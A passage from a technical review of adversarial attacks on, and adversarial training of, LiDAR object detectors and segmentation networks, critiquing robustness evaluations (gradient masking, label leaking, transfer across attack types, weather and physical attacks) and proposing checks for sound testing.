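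Label leaking could explain the LiDAR scores, since Zhang and colleagues trained on one-round alterations computed from the true boxes. They don't propose this explanation, and some evidence counts against it. Their test attack took 40 rounds, and Kurakin and colleagues found that label leaking disappears with multi-round attacks, presumably because the alterations are less predictable. PGD also starts from a random perturbation, which was enough to prevent label leaking in one-round training in *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018).

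Researchers also disagree on the cause. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even when the training attack didn't use true labels. It describes the effect as a natural result of single-step training, after which a step along the gradient can lower the loss instead of raising it.

Label leaking also doesn't explain why only some detectors have inflated scores. SECOND, PDV and Part-A² are all pure voxel networks. Voxel-RCNN, the only other one, also scores higher under attack (78.42) than on clean scans (76.61) with BAFT. The four detectors that use pillars, raw points, or points and voxels together never score higher when their points move. This suggests that the inflation is related to the voxels.

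### Why gradients mislead on voxel networks

Most voxel detectors start by averaging the points in each occupied voxel $V$. If the voxel contains $N_V$ points, its feature and the resulting gradients are

$$f_V = \frac{1}{N_V}\sum_{p_i\in V} p_i, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial p_i} = \frac{1}{N_V}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial f_V}$$

The second expression is the same for every point in the voxel, so a gradient attack pushes them all the same way and can't change the shape they form.

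The attack can also fail to change a voxel's mean as intended, because the gradient doesn't account for points crossing into another voxel. Suppose a voxel 5 cm wide contains three points at 1, 2 and 4.5 cm from its left edge, so their mean is 2.5 cm, and the gradient indicates that a larger mean would raise the loss. The attack moves all three points 1 cm to the right, which should raise the mean to 3.5 cm. But the third point is now at 5.5 cm, in the next voxel, and the two that remain, at 2 and 3 cm, still have a mean of 2.5 cm. The next voxel, which may have been empty, has also gained a point.

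Zhang and colleagues reversed every attack step, moving the points in the direction that should lower the loss according to the gradient. The next table compares the two directions for SECOND under a 10 cm PGD attack. At the standard voxel size (first row), the reversed attack did much more damage.

| SECOND's voxel size | mAP ratio, ordinary direction | mAP ratio, reversed direction |
|---|---|---|
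| 5 × 5 × 10 cm | 93.77% | 70.80% |
| 10 × 10 × 20 cm | 101.10% | 74.23% |
| 16 × 16 × 40 cm | 93.61% | 97.37% |
| 20 × 20 × 40 cm | 89.55% | 101.78% |

With large voxels, fewer points cross a boundary, so the gradient becomes more reliable. The ordinary attack then does some damage to the detector, while the reversed attack slightly helps it.

Zhang and colleagues kept the standard voxel sizes and used the reversed direction in their later experiments, which offers another explanation for the inflated scores. Adversarial training may have made SECOND's gradients more reliable. If so, the attack's 40 reversed steps would help the detector by moving the points towards places where it finds the true boxes more easily.

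With 20 cm voxels, however, this help raised the score by less than 2%, while the trained SECOND gained almost 30% over its clean score. The reversed direction may therefore have affected training too. If the inner attack also ran in reverse, the detector learned from scans that contained hints about the true boxes, which would be a form of label leaking. Attacking the trained detector in both directions would be an easy test.

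It also matters which network's gradients produced the test scans. Zhang and colleagues don't state whether they computed new attacks against each adversarially trained detector or reused scans made against the ordinary one. Reused scans would be an easier test, because they exploit the weaknesses of a network with different weights. Reuse would also rule out the idea that the adversarially trained detector's own gradients were helping it, and make label leaking more likely.

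### Attacks borrowed from other networks

An attacker can avoid a detector's misleading gradients by using another network's gradients instead. The next table gives each undefended detector's mAP ratio under a 10 cm PGD attack for each network that supplied the gradients. The segmentation network is a PointNet++, which, like PointRCNN, works on raw points.

| Target | Its own gradients | PointRCNN's gradients | Segmentation network's gradients |
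|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | 70.80% | 49.77% | 48.09% |
| Voxel-RCNN | 80.24% | 58.47% | 59.95% |
| PDV | 61.61% | 59.69% | 61.72% |
| Part-A² | 75.11% | 52.59% | 47.43% |
| PV-RCNN | 49.80% | 50.65% | 43.20% |
| PointPillars | 7.28% | 81.29% | 80.23% |
| 3DSSD | 19.07% | 55.52% | 62.15% |
| PointRCNN | 14.44% | – | 56.88% |

Attacks borrowed from other networks damage SECOND, Voxel-RCNN and Part-A² far more than attacks computed from each detector's own gradients. Point networks give each point its own gradient, which probably makes attacks computed on them more precise.

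A borrowed attack is a black-box attack, since it doesn't use the target's weights. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) explains that a black-box attack should never beat the best white-box attack, because a white-box attacker has all the information a black-box attacker has, and more. If the black-box attack does win, the white-box search has missed a stronger attack. A likely cause is gradient masking, where the model looks robust only because its gradients mislead the attacker.

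The same paper lists another warning sign, which is a one-step attack doing more damage than a multi-round one. PDV shows this sign, as its mAP ratio falls to 59.35% after one step but only to 61.61% after 40 rounds of PGD. For Part-A² and Voxel-RCNN, one step does slightly more damage than a multi-round attack with momentum, which carries over part of each earlier step.

The apparent advantage of voxel networks shrinks when each detector faces the strongest attack in the study. SECOND's ratio falls to 41.92% under a momentum attack computed on the segmentation network, and Voxel-RCNN's falls to 47.80% under one computed on detectors trained on Waymo. PointRCNN's stays at 14.44%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that voxel detectors are generally more robust than point-based ones. Their figures support this, but the margin is about half of that measured with the white-box attack, and a better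 white-box attack might reduce it further.

The reported tests don't include borrowed attacks, meaning those made with another network, on the adversarially trained detectors. For SECOND, this would be the most informative test available. The ordinary SECOND scores 49.30 mAP under its own reversed attack and about 33.5 under the segmentation network's, so the comparison of 49.30 with 84.99 relies on an attack that was already weak against the ordinary model. If the trained SECOND still scored around 65 on scans made with the segmentation network or PointRCNN, its robustness would be much easier to believe.

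The gains for PointPillars, 3DSSD and PointRCNN are more credible because, at least before adversarial training, attacks built from their own gradients lower their scores far more than attacks built from another model's gradients. Together, these three detectors recover half of the mAP they lose to the attack, about the same as the average for all five detectors whose scores don't rise under attack. The estimate that adversarial training recovers about half of the loss therefore doesn't depend on the voxel detectors. But single-step training can itself cause gradient masking, so after training, these three detectors also need to be tested with attacks built from other models' gradients.

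### The same warning sign in segmentation

In *LiDAR-SHIELD*, Gkillas and colleagues found that Square Attack lowered LENet's mIoU on SemanticKITTI to 19.5, while PGD lowered it to 38.3. The results are largely comparable because both attacks targeted the same network, with a clean score of 64.7, and could change each value in the range image by at most 0.3.

Square Attack was allowed 1,000 queries to the network, while PGD took 40 gradient steps from a single start. With more steps or more starts, PGD might do as well as Square Attack.

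The step size limits PGD further. PGD starts from the clean image and changes each value by one fortieth of the budget per step, so a value reaches the limit only if its gradient keeps the same sign in all 40 steps. If the sign differs in ten of them, the value ends up halfway to the limit. Square Attack instead changes whole squares by the full budget.

Raising the budget to 0.5 doesn't make up the difference, as PGD still leaves an mIoU of 34.7. On SemanticPOSS, raising it from 0.3 to 0.5 lowers the score only from 29.1 to 28.8, although the attacker may change each value by two thirds more. *Obfuscated Gradients* also lists this kind of stalling as a sign of masked gradients, but a search that is too short could also cause it.

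Gkillas and colleagues say white-box attacks give an upper bound on adversarial risk, but their own Square Attack result contradicts this. They also used PGD to measure LENet's robustness in their earlier comparison of purification with adversarial retraining. Retraining recovered 40% to 50% of the lost mIoU in that test, but it might recover a smaller share under Square Attack.

Their detection results show no such reversal. LiDAttack, a black-box method that searches for harmful places to add points, left SECOND with about 75% of its mAP on KITTI, while white-box injection left as little as 65%. But the attack budgets differ, as LiDAttack adds 20 points near each target and the white-box attack adds 300 to the whole scan.

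### What a weak inner attack does to training

Testing a model with a weak attack overstates its robustness. A weak inner attack, the one used during training, leaves the model vulnerable because training lowers the loss only on the alterations that this attack finds. If those are mild, the network learns to handle them, but harmful ones still cause errors.

Almost all the robustness measured in Kurakin and colleagues' ImageNet classifier was to a weak, single-step attack. They trained it on this attack, which alters each image to push it towards its least likely class. At the largest budget, the classifier labelled 73.9% of images correctly under the single-step attack, compared with 29.5% for an ordinary network. Under the multi-step version, it labelled 1.5% correctly, compared with 0.7% for the ordinary network.

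Zhang and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of how strong the training attack was for LiDAR. They trained with one attack round and a budget of 5 cm, and also tested ordinary detectors with a one-step attack of that size. The ratios below come from their reported mAP scores.

| Detector | mAP kept under a one-step attack of 5 cm |
|---|---|
| Part-A² | 97% |
| Voxel-RCNN | 97% |
| SECOND | 94% |
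| PV-RCNN | 93% |
| PDV | 88% |
| 3DSSD | 79% |
| PointRCNN | 70% |
| PointPillars | 63% |

For SECOND and Part-A², the altered training scans were thus barely harder than clean ones. Such mild training seems unlikely to add 27 to 36 points against a 40-round attack with twice the budget. PointPillars and PointRCNN trained on scans that clearly impaired detection, so their gains are more plausible.

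The training attack may have been weaker still. Zhang and colleagues set each step of their multi-round attacks to one thirtieth of the budget but give no separate value for the single round used in training. If they kept the same setting, that step covered less than 2 mm of the permitted 5 cm and most of the movement came from PGD's random start, so the method would be close to training on random noise.

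Single-step training can also cause a network to mask its gradients, as happens in catastrophic overfitting. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) compared image classifiers trained in different ways and identified three that masked their gradients. Two came from single-step adversarial training with a large budget, and the third came from ordinary training with clipped gradients. According to the paper, another warning sign is a large gap between the results of a reasonable one-step attack and those of stronger attacks.

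### Rankings that depend on the attack

*Hi-ALPS* (2025) points out that when an attack fools a detector, we can't tell from the result alone whether the detector is fragile or the attack is strong. It therefore tests six LiDAR detectors at increasing levels of perturbation, starting with a simple heuristic and moving on to established attacks.

This ambiguity helps explain why studies rank the same kinds of detector in opposite orders. In *LiDAR-SHIELD*, PointPillars is far weaker than the voxel-based SECOND when the attacker moves points, and somewhat weaker when the attacker removes them. The order reverses when the attacker adds points within 30 cm of the most sensitive places, with PointPillars keeping 87.85% of its mAP on KITTI and SECOND keeping 71.73%. The same happens on scans from CARLA, a driving simulator.

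Chandorkar and colleagues found the opposite order for both moved and added points. The next table shows what share of its average precision on cars each detector lost on nuScenes.

| Detector | Points moved | Points added | Points removed | LiDAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint (voxel) | 65.5% | 3.9% | 15.1% | −0.1% |
| FocalFormer3D (voxel) | 38.9% | 7.8% | 20.6% | 0.3% |
| PillarNeSt (pillar) | 20.2% | 32.2% | 24.6% | 0.0% |
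| PointPillars (pillar) | 10.0% | 85.4% | 25.9% | 0.0% |

Besides accurate detectors' reliance on fine geometry, they cite coarse pillars, which extra points easily disrupt. The pillar explanation fits their results but can't be a general rule, because in *LiDAR-SHIELD* PointPillars copes better with extra points than with moved ones. Neither study tested its detectors against the other's attacks, so the cause of the disagreement remains unclear.

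*Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) gives another ranking of detectors, based on attacks with spoofed points. The attack success rate dropped faster against PointRCNN than against PointPillars and Apollo 5.0, the detector from an open driving platform. The paper tentatively concludes that point-wise features are more robust than voxel or bird's-eye-view features. However, Zhang and colleagues found PointRCNN among the most fragile detectors when points are moved.

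The last column of the table should be read with particular caution because the attack may have been weak. LiDAttack lowered these detectors' average precision by at most 2.6% on any group of objects, and Chandorkar and colleagues take this as evidence that the models resist black-box attacks. But a version of LiDAttack lowered SECOND's mAP by about 25% in *LiDAR-SHIELD*, and borrowed gradients, also a black-box method, halved it in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

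Results also conflict on whether detectors are more robust on denser scans. Zhang and colleagues found that PDV kept 61.61% of its mAP on KITTI and 84.37% on Waymo under the same 10 cm attack, and they attribute the difference to Waymo's higher resolution. In Chandorkar and colleagues' tests, moving points reduced CenterPoint's average precision on cars by 65.5% in the sparse nuScenes scans and by 91.0% in the denser Waymo scans. PDV's result comes from a white-box attack on a voxel network, so misleading gradients may explain part of its apparent robustness on Waymo.

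### Checks for a sound evaluation

*Obfuscated Gradients* lists five warning signs, and most can serve as tests for a LiDAR model. Its list is a guide, since masked gradients don't always show up in the same way. With additions for point clouds and label leaking, a sound evaluation of an adversarially trained model would include these checks:

1. **Attack the trained weights.** Compute the attack afresh against the final model, sort the points into voxels again after every round, and use several random starts. For voxel networks, try both directions and report the lower score.
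2. **Borrow gradients and use queries.** Attack the model with scans made on a point-based detector and a segmentation network, and with a black-box search such as Square Attack or LiDAttack. The white-box attack should do at least as much damage under the same budget.
3. **Raise the budget.** The score should keep falling and approach zero once the attacker can move points without limit.
4. **Compare one step with many.** A multi-round attack should do more damage than a single step of suitable size.
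5. **Search at random.** If gradients find no harmful alteration within the budget, random sampling shouldn't find one either. *Obfuscated Gradients* suggests 100,000 samples or more, which means 100,000 forward passes for each scan, so a team could do this only for a small selection.
6. **Hide the labels.** Repeat the attack using the model's own predictions on the clean scan in place of the true labels. If the score drops, the labelled attack was probably leaking information.

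*Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2024) gives an example of an image classifier that passes such checks. The classifier's accuracy under 20-round PGD was 43.65% at the usual budget, then fell to 10.70%, 0.49% and 0% as the budget doubled three times. Accuracy was 59.17% on attack images made using another network, so that attack was weaker than the white-box one, as it should be. The random search is the least convincing check because it used only 100 samples per image.

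A model can pass the five standard tests and still be less robust than it seems. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) describes four defences that passed the standard tests even though one term of the attack's loss dominated the gradient and led the search in a poor direction. The same problem could arise with LiDAR, because a detector's loss combines separate terms for class, position, size and heading. Attacking each term separately, as well as their sum, would help to detect it.

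Measured robustness also depends on the metric. Chandorkar and colleagues found that attacks disturb a detected object's heading more than its position or size. A car's planning software uses the heading to predict where another vehicle will go, so an evaluation should report both mAP and the heading errors for objects that the detector still finds.

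## Does training against one attack protect against another?

A detector that passes all these checks for moved points can still fail when an attacker deletes or adds points. Tests on single objects suggest that training against one attack gives only partial, uneven protection against others, but there is much less evidence for full LiDAR scans.

### What a shifted scan can imitate

A detector may be trained on scans whose points have been moved by up to 5 cm. These scans have as many points as the originals, and none of them is missing the points of a real pedestrian or contains a car that wasn't there before.

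Removing points changes a scan very differently from shifting them. In a scan of 120,000 points, a 2% budget lets the attacker delete 2,400, enough to erase 48 objects with 50 points each or 300 with eight points each. In most scenes, the attacker could therefore erase every distant road user. A 5 cm shift can't do this, because hiding a pedestrian's points in the wall behind them may require moving the points by metres.

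Moving points and removing them can have similar effects close to the sensor. If a shift puts one point exactly on top of another, PointNet gives the same output as if one of them had been removed, because it keeps only the maximum of each feature. The sensor simulated in *ATLAS* measures 2,651 horizontal angles per turn, so neighbouring points on a surface facing it are about 5 cm apart at 21 m. Within that distance, a 5 cm shift can have the same effect as removing scattered points, but never the same effect as removing a whole object. Training against moved points might therefore help a little against removal on nearby cars, but probably very little on a distant pedestrian.

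### Why protection against one attack can weaken another

Image research also gives reason to doubt that training against one attack protects against another. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that in a simple statistical problem a model can't be robust to two types of alteration at once.

For example, suppose a detector has to decide whether a cluster of points is a pedestrian ($y=+1$) or a bush ($y=-1$), and the two are equally common. It has one reliable clue, the number of points, written as $c=y$. It also has many faint clues from the exact positions of the points, each equal to $\eta y$ plus random noise, where $\eta$ is small. An attacker who moves points can change every faint clue by $2\eta$ but can't change $c$. An attacker who adds or deletes points can flip the sign of $c$ but doesn't change the faint clues.

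1. Move the points of a pedestrian. The count still gives $c=+1$, and the faint clues now centre on $\eta-2\eta=-\eta$.
2. Add points to a bush. The count now gives $c=+1$, and the faint clues still centre on $-\eta$.

The altered pedestrian and the altered bush look the same to the detector, so any answer it gives is wrong for one of them. Against an attacker who can either move points or add and delete them, it can do no better than random guessing. Yet it could resist moved points alone perfectly by relying on the number of points, and added or deleted points alone by relying on the faint clues, if there are enough of them.

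PDV's use of point counts comes close to this example, though real scans don't divide so neatly into two kinds of clue. Small shifts hardly change those counts, so training PDV against moved points could make it rely more on the counts and become easier to attack by deleting points. This is a guess, but anyone with the trained detector could check it.

In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang and colleagues (2019) tested adversarially trained image classifiers against five types of attack. Training a classifier against one type didn't always make it robust to another, and sometimes made it less robust.

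### The missing test on LiDAR scans

Zhang and colleagues tested each adversarially trained detector only against the kind of attack it had trained on, so their results don't show whether a detector trained on moved points withstands attacks that delete points. They could find out without further training by testing their existing models against the other two kinds of attack. With three versions of each of the eight detectors, this would take 48 evaluations.

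Chandorkar and colleagues note that very few studies examine the adversarial robustness of LiDAR-only detectors, and that the existing studies cover older models. Unsurprisingly, the narrower question of whether training against one attack protects against another has received little attention.

In their 2025 paper on purification, Gkillas and colleagues state that adversarial training generalises poorly to unseen threats, citing a broad review of adversarial machine learning across several industries (Pelekis and colleagues, 2025). Their own experiments don't test this directly, because all their comparisons of defences use the same gradient attack at different strengths. Their retraining baseline recovered 40% to 50% of the lost mIoU. If it used blurred images, as Zhou and colleagues' original method did, this result would be a rare and fairly encouraging measurement of transfer on LiDAR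 scans.

### Tests on single objects

Researchers have tested classifiers of single objects more thoroughly. In *Extending Adversarial Attacks and Defenses to Deep 3D Point Cloud Classifiers*, Liu, Yu and Su (2019) trained PointNet on 16 classes of computer-designed objects, each object with 1,024 points. The attack they used during training took a single gradient step with a budget shared by the whole object, so a few sensitive points could move far while the rest hardly moved. They then tested the network against other ways of moving points. The table gives error rates on objects that the ordinary network classified correctly before the attack.

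| Attack in the test | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| One step, shared budget (used in training) | 39.8% | 7.3% |
| Ten steps, shared budget | 74.2% | 37.1% |
| Ten steps, shared budget, longest moves shortened | 45.2% | 32.6% |
| A few sensitive points moved far | 40.9% | 9.0% |
| Ten steps, every point moved equally | 64.5% | 59.1% |
| Ten steps, points kept on the object's surface | 4.3% | 6.8% |

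Adversarial training removed 82% of the errors caused by the attack it used and 78% of those caused by moving a few points far, but only 8% of those caused by moving every point equally. This gap comes from how the movement is spread over the points. The total movement was similar, averaging 0.7 for the equal shifts and 0.6 for the ten-step attack with a shared budget. The network seems to have learned to ignore outliers, which doesn't help against equal shifts because they create none.

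The protection was inconsistent even among these attacks, which all work by moving points. When the points stayed on the object's surface, the adversarially trained network made slightly more errors than the ordinary one, though the difference of 2.5 percentage points could be due to chance.

In later work on classifiers, the accuracy of an adversarially trained baseline also varies widely by attack, from 8.63% to 80.39% (*Sample-adaptive Augmentation for Point Cloud Recognition Against Real-world Corruptions*, 2023).

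Rotation is another gap. *ART-Point* (2022) notes that earlier adversarial training for point clouds dealt only with shifted or removed points, and it develops a separate attack and training method for rotated objects. Turning a 4.5 m car by 10° doesn't change its shape, but it moves the bumpers by about 39 cm, far beyond a 5 cm limit on point shifts.

### Training on several attacks at once

An obvious answer is to include several kinds of attack in training. Let $A_i(x)$ be the altered version of scan $x$ that attack $i$ produces, and let there be $m$ kinds of attack. A team can train on the average loss or on the worst one:

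$$L_{\mathrm{avg}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L(\theta, A_i(x), y), \qquad L_{\mathrm{worst}} = \max_{i=1,\dots,m} L(\theta, A_i(x), y)$$

The average version lets every attack influence each update, even an attack that the model already resists. The worst-case version trains only on the attack that currently does the most damage on each scan, which follows the min-max formula more closely.

Worst-case training can neglect weaker attacks when one attack dominates. Undefended PointPillars does far worse against moved points than against deleted or added ones. If the training losses followed the same order, PointPillars would train almost entirely on moved points until it resisted them fairly well. Moved and deleted points damage SECOND about equally (leaving 49.30 and 47.30 mAP), so it would probably train on both from the start.

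Worst-case training and averaging both run all $m$ inner attacks on every scan. With $K$ rounds per attack, worst-case training takes about $mK+1$ pairs of forward and backward passes, plus a few forward passes to compare the final losses. Averaging takes $mK+m$ pairs, because every altered scan contributes to the update. Running only one of the attacks on each scan requires less computation. The table applies these counts to three kinds of attack and 80 epochs on KITTI.

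| Training | Pairs per scan | Total, $K=1$ | Total, $K=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attack per scan | $K+1$ | 0.6 million | 3.3 million |
| Worst of three | $3K+1$ | 1.2 million | 9.2 million |
| Average of three | $3K+3$ | 1.8 million | 9.8 million |

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Analyzing Robust Point Cloud Recognition*, applied one attack to each training example, which they call hybrid training. They divided the training objects of each class into equal parts, attacked each part by adding 200 points, removing 300 or moving points with PGD, and added the attacked objects to the clean data. They then tested the classifiers against eleven attacks.

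The next table averages accuracy over four networks (PointNet, PointNet++, DGCNN and PointConv). Without a defence, these networks averaged 88.7% on clean objects. The last column shows what share of the accuracy lost to the attack was recovered by hybrid training.

| Attack | Similar attack in training? | No defence | Hybrid training | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Yes | 19.7% | 79.8% | 87% |
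| Adding 100 points | Yes | 78.2% | 86.4% | 77% |
| Removing 200 points | Yes | 70.2% | 84.0% | 74% |
| AOF (smooth, large-scale distortion) | No | 57.2% | 75.8% | 59% |
| KNN (neighbours stay close together) | No | 60.3% | 75.4% | 53% |
| GeoA3 (preserves curvature) | No | 72.7% | 81.1% | 52% |
| SIA (moves along the surface) | No | 31.2% | 54.4% | 40% |
| L3A (search that avoids local optima) | No | 48.8% | 56.6% | 20% |

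Hybrid training recovered at least 74% of the performance lost to the three kinds of attack used in training, and between 20% and 59% of that lost to the five unfamiliar ones. Protection did carry over to new attacks, but L3A still caused most of the errors it had caused before hybrid training.

The apparent failure to generalise in the L3A result may be partly due to a weak inner attack. PGD could change each coordinate by up to 0.20 during training, while the unfamiliar attacks in the test could change it by only 0.16. In theory, the min-max formula therefore already covered the altered objects, and training should have dealt with them if the inner attack had found the true maximum. But Ji and colleagues' PGD projects each moved point onto the surface it came from, so it searches only part of the permitted set. Adding more kinds of attack to the training wouldn't fix that, though a better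 search might.

An attacker with the defended network's gradients would probably also do more damage than these results show. Ji and colleagues built every attack on a separate PointNet, without the gradients of the network under test, because they wanted a realistic attacker with no access to the model.

For the other four networks in the benchmark, the scores for hybrid training under KNN and another attack, AdvPC, are identical to those for a different defence. This looks like a copying error, so the averages above exclude those networks. One summary also lists 76.26% for hybrid training on PointNet under SIA, but the full results list 53.08% for it and 76.26% for a combination of three defences.

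Training on all three kinds of attack still does not cover their combinations. For example, an attacker can delete some points and move others in the same scan. Three kinds of attack give four such combinations, and training on each would add another inner attack. Ji and colleagues say their method already takes significantly more computation to train, and they call for ways to reduce it.

### Scans that a diffusion model generates

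The attacks above alter a real scan and limit how far the result may differ from the original. *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis* (Bouras, Makris and colleagues, 2026) drops this limit and generates a new range image instead. It uses a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic data by removing the noise in small steps.

1. Start from random noise and a map that gives the intended class of every pixel, such as road or car.
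2. Let the diffusion model remove noise normally for the first 25 of 50 steps, so that the layout of the scene takes shape.
3. In each remaining step, turn the current state into a range image, run a segmentation network on it and compute the gradient of the loss against the map.
4. Push the state in the direction that increases this loss, and continue with the next step.

If $z$ is the diffusion model's compressed version of the image and $g$ is the gradient of the loss, the push is

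$$z \leftarrow z + s\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}$$

where $s$ sets the strength. With $s=6$, the mIoU of CENet, the network that supplied the gradients, fell by 46.8% compared with images generated from the same noise without the push. RangeNet++, which played no part in the attack, lost 40.1%. A standard measure of realism hardly changed, at 108.6 compared with 106.9 (lower is better). Some pixels changed by almost 2, while the strongest conventional attack in the comparison changed them by about 0.12.

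Such images have no $\epsilon$ that developers could train against. They could still add the images to the training set, but making each one takes 25 gradient computations through the segmentation network and 50 passes through the diffusion model. Bouras and colleagues didn't test an adversarially trained network, so their results don't show whether existing training helps.

The threat is also less clear than the percentages suggest. The networks perform poorly on the generated images even without an attack, with an mIoU of 9.19 for CENet and 18.91 for RangeNet++, so CENet's 46.8% drop is only about four points. The scores for cars are clearer evidence of a threat, since CENet's IoU fell from 42.06 to 5.83.

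A harder problem is that the labels may be wrong. A small shift leaves the original label correct, but a generated image's only label is the map from step 1, and the push can change the scene so that it no longer matches that map. A network that correctly recognises the changed scene would then count as fooled, which could also explain why RangeNet++ makes so many errors on images made to fool CENet. To use the attack on the road, someone would also have to replace the car's whole sensor feed with an invented scene, which would be dangerous even if the segmentation were perfect.

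### Why bad weather is a different test from a new attacker

Adversarial training may also help with changes that no attacker designed, such as fog, a faulty sensor or unfamiliar cars. Several LiDAR studies report such gains, which are the best evidence that the training does more than teach a network to resist one attack. But these gains do not establish that the network would resist a new attack, because a network does well in fog if its average loss over foggy scans is low, whereas an attacker looks for the single worst alteration.

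Zhang and colleagues found that undefended detectors kept 62.27% of their mAP on average when an attacker deleted the 2% of points with the largest gradients. Deleting a further 5% of the points at random lowered this only to 61.98%. A detector may therefore tolerate many random deletions and still fail when an attacker chooses which few points to delete.

Training on random changes gave little protection against attacks in the same study. PA-AUG, a method that randomly drops, mixes and jitters parts of each object during training, makes detectors more robust to corrupted scans. But it raised the average mAP ratio by only 0.6 percentage points under attacks that move points, 1.2 under attacks that delete them and 0.9 under attacks that add them. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because corrupted scans and adversarial examples have different distributions.

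Two studies of single objects found more transfer in this direction. *Sample-adaptive Augmentation* trains a classifier to withstand corruption, and its method beat other defences against added and deleted points, by up to 4.5% when the attacker deleted 200 points. *Target-Guided Adversarial Point Cloud Transformer Towards Recognition Against Real-world Corruptions* (2024) reports an improvement of up to 7.29% in the same test and 74.31% accuracy when the attacker moved points. The attacker in that study had to produce a particular wrong class, which is harder than producing any wrong class, so its scores would probably be lower if any wrong class counted.

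### Sensor faults and snow

Zhang and colleagues also tested BAFT, their balanced form of adversarial training, on five kinds of corrupted KITTI scan. They removed 32 of the 64 laser beams, simulated snow, deleted half the points on each object, added random errors with a standard deviation of 6 cm, or copied 0.8% of the points to places several metres away to imitate interference from other LiDARs. They report that detectors trained with BAFT consistently did better than ordinary ones. Training the SECOND detector on scans with deleted points raised its mAP by 3.12% when half the beams were missing.

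The same training also raised SECOND's score on clean scans, from 69.64 to 70.34, so part of that gain is unrelated to corruption. The corruptions also resemble the training attacks quite closely. Missing beams and incomplete objects both remove points, random errors move them, and interference adds them. Snow is the least similar of the five, which makes it the most interesting case.

### Fog

Batten and Lomuscio (2025), in *Improving Weather-based OOD Generalisation in Lidar-based Object Detection Models via Adversarial Training*, tested detectors on 1,732 scans recorded in real fog. They trained PointRCNN on 3,469 clear-weather scans that they had altered in two ways.

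Fog reflects some of the laser light, so the sensor records a ring of false points close to the car. To imitate this with little computation, Batten and Lomuscio take the weakest and most distant points and move them along their laser rays to a fixed distance from the sensor. They then run an inner attack that can change each coordinate by up to 0.1%, or 5 cm at 50 m. The table gives average precision on the easiest objects in each class.

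| Training scans | Cars: clear | Cars: fog | Cyclists: clear | Cyclists: fog | Pedestrians: clear | Pedestrians: fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.9 | 39.5 | 44.2 | 21.0 | 35.4 | 19.5 |
| Attack only | 66.9 | 33.4 | 40.7 | 15.0 | 38.8 | 17.6 |
| False ring only | 69.7 | 35.7 | 37.2 | 16.6 | 27.2 | 18.2 |
| False ring and attack | 66.0 | 35.7 | 43.8 | 24.8 | 33.3 | 27.5 |
| False ring and attack, plus ordinary scans | 72.2 | 45.0 | 39.6 | 19.9 | 33.3 | 32.4 |

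The last method raised precision in fog by 5.5 points for cars and 12.9 for pedestrians but lowered it by 1.1 for cyclists. The row for the attack alone is the closest to a test of transfer, since those detectors were trained only on small shifts and then tested in fog. They did worse than ordinary detectors on cars and cyclists. The results for pedestrians were mixed, with a small loss on the easiest ones but a rise from 17.5 to 26.4 on those of medium difficulty.

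The results don't include training on ordinary scans combined with the false ring but without the attack, so we can't tell how much the inner attack contributed to the best result. Training on ordinary scans combined with an existing fog simulation, without the attack, reached 43.1 for cars and 26.2 for pedestrians, so roughly two thirds of the gain for cars and half of the gain for pedestrians is possible without adversarial training.

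### Objects of unusual size

Most cars in a dataset are of similar size, and a detector trained on them becomes biased towards that size. *ScAR* (Lu and Radha, 2023) exploits this by making objects larger or smaller. Its defence is to train on objects rescaled so that their sizes are spread evenly over a chosen range. The rescaling needs no gradients, so the defence is closer to data augmentation than to adversarial training with an inner attack. The table gives SECOND's recall on KITTI (the share of objects it finds with a sufficiently accurate box) when every object changes size by the same percentage.

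| Change in size | Ordinary training | Trained on changes up to 20% | Trained on changes up to 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40% | 0.00 | 0.14 | 49.13 |
| −20% | 17.45 | 60.35 | 64.95 |
| −10% | 60.54 | 68.87 | 66.32 |
| +10% | 69.67 | 73.81 | 72.15 |
| +20% | 48.64 | 70.29 | 74.08 |
| +40% | 7.37 | 21.81 | 66.16 |

SECOND gets excellent protection within the trained range and loses almost no accuracy on ordinary objects, but most of the protection disappears outside that range. The detector trained on size changes of up to 20% finds 60.35% of objects shrunk by 20% and practically none of those shrunk by 40%. On Waymo, the same training lowered recall for objects enlarged by 40%, from 12.21% to 8.63%.

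The test counts a box only if it overlaps the true one by at least 0.7, which is stricter than it looks. If a car shrinks by 20% in every direction and the detector draws a box of the usual size around it, the overlap is $0.8^3 \approx 0.51$, so the car counts as missed. If the car shrinks by 10%, the overlap is 0.73, which is just enough. Many of the "missed" cars may have had a box of the wrong size in the right place, which is far less dangerous than no box.

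An attacker who can choose a different size for each object does more damage. When Lu and Radha searched for the smallest harmful size change within 20%, the ordinary detector's recall fell to 14.30%, while a detector trained on that range reached 59.86%. When the search could go up to 40%, the trained detector's recall was only 21.02%. The result is the same for attacks as for natural size changes, probably because size is a single number and training can cover its whole range. An attacker who can move 100,000 points has far more possible changes to search.

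### New datasets

Lehner and colleagues (2022) train a detector on adversarially deformed objects to make it more accurate on datasets it hasn't seen. According to Zhang and colleagues, the method, 3D-VField, moves each object's points along the laser rays, so the sensor could still have measured them. Better accuracy on unfamiliar objects and scans wouldn't show that the detector resists an attacker who adds or deletes points.

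Adversarial training can also fall short when the attack is familiar but the scans are new. Gkillas and colleagues attribute the small benefit of adversarial retraining in their test drive to this, since the method relies on labelled scans from the setting where the car will operate.

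## Does the protection hold against physical attacks?

Researchers have trained a few models against simulated physical attacks, which change what the sensor records, and the results were mostly good. But nobody appears to have trained a LiDAR model on digital attacks and then tested it against physical ones.

### What the sensor's geometry allows

Every LiDAR point lies on a laser beam whose direction the sensor sets, so we can write it as

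$$p_i = r_i u_i$$

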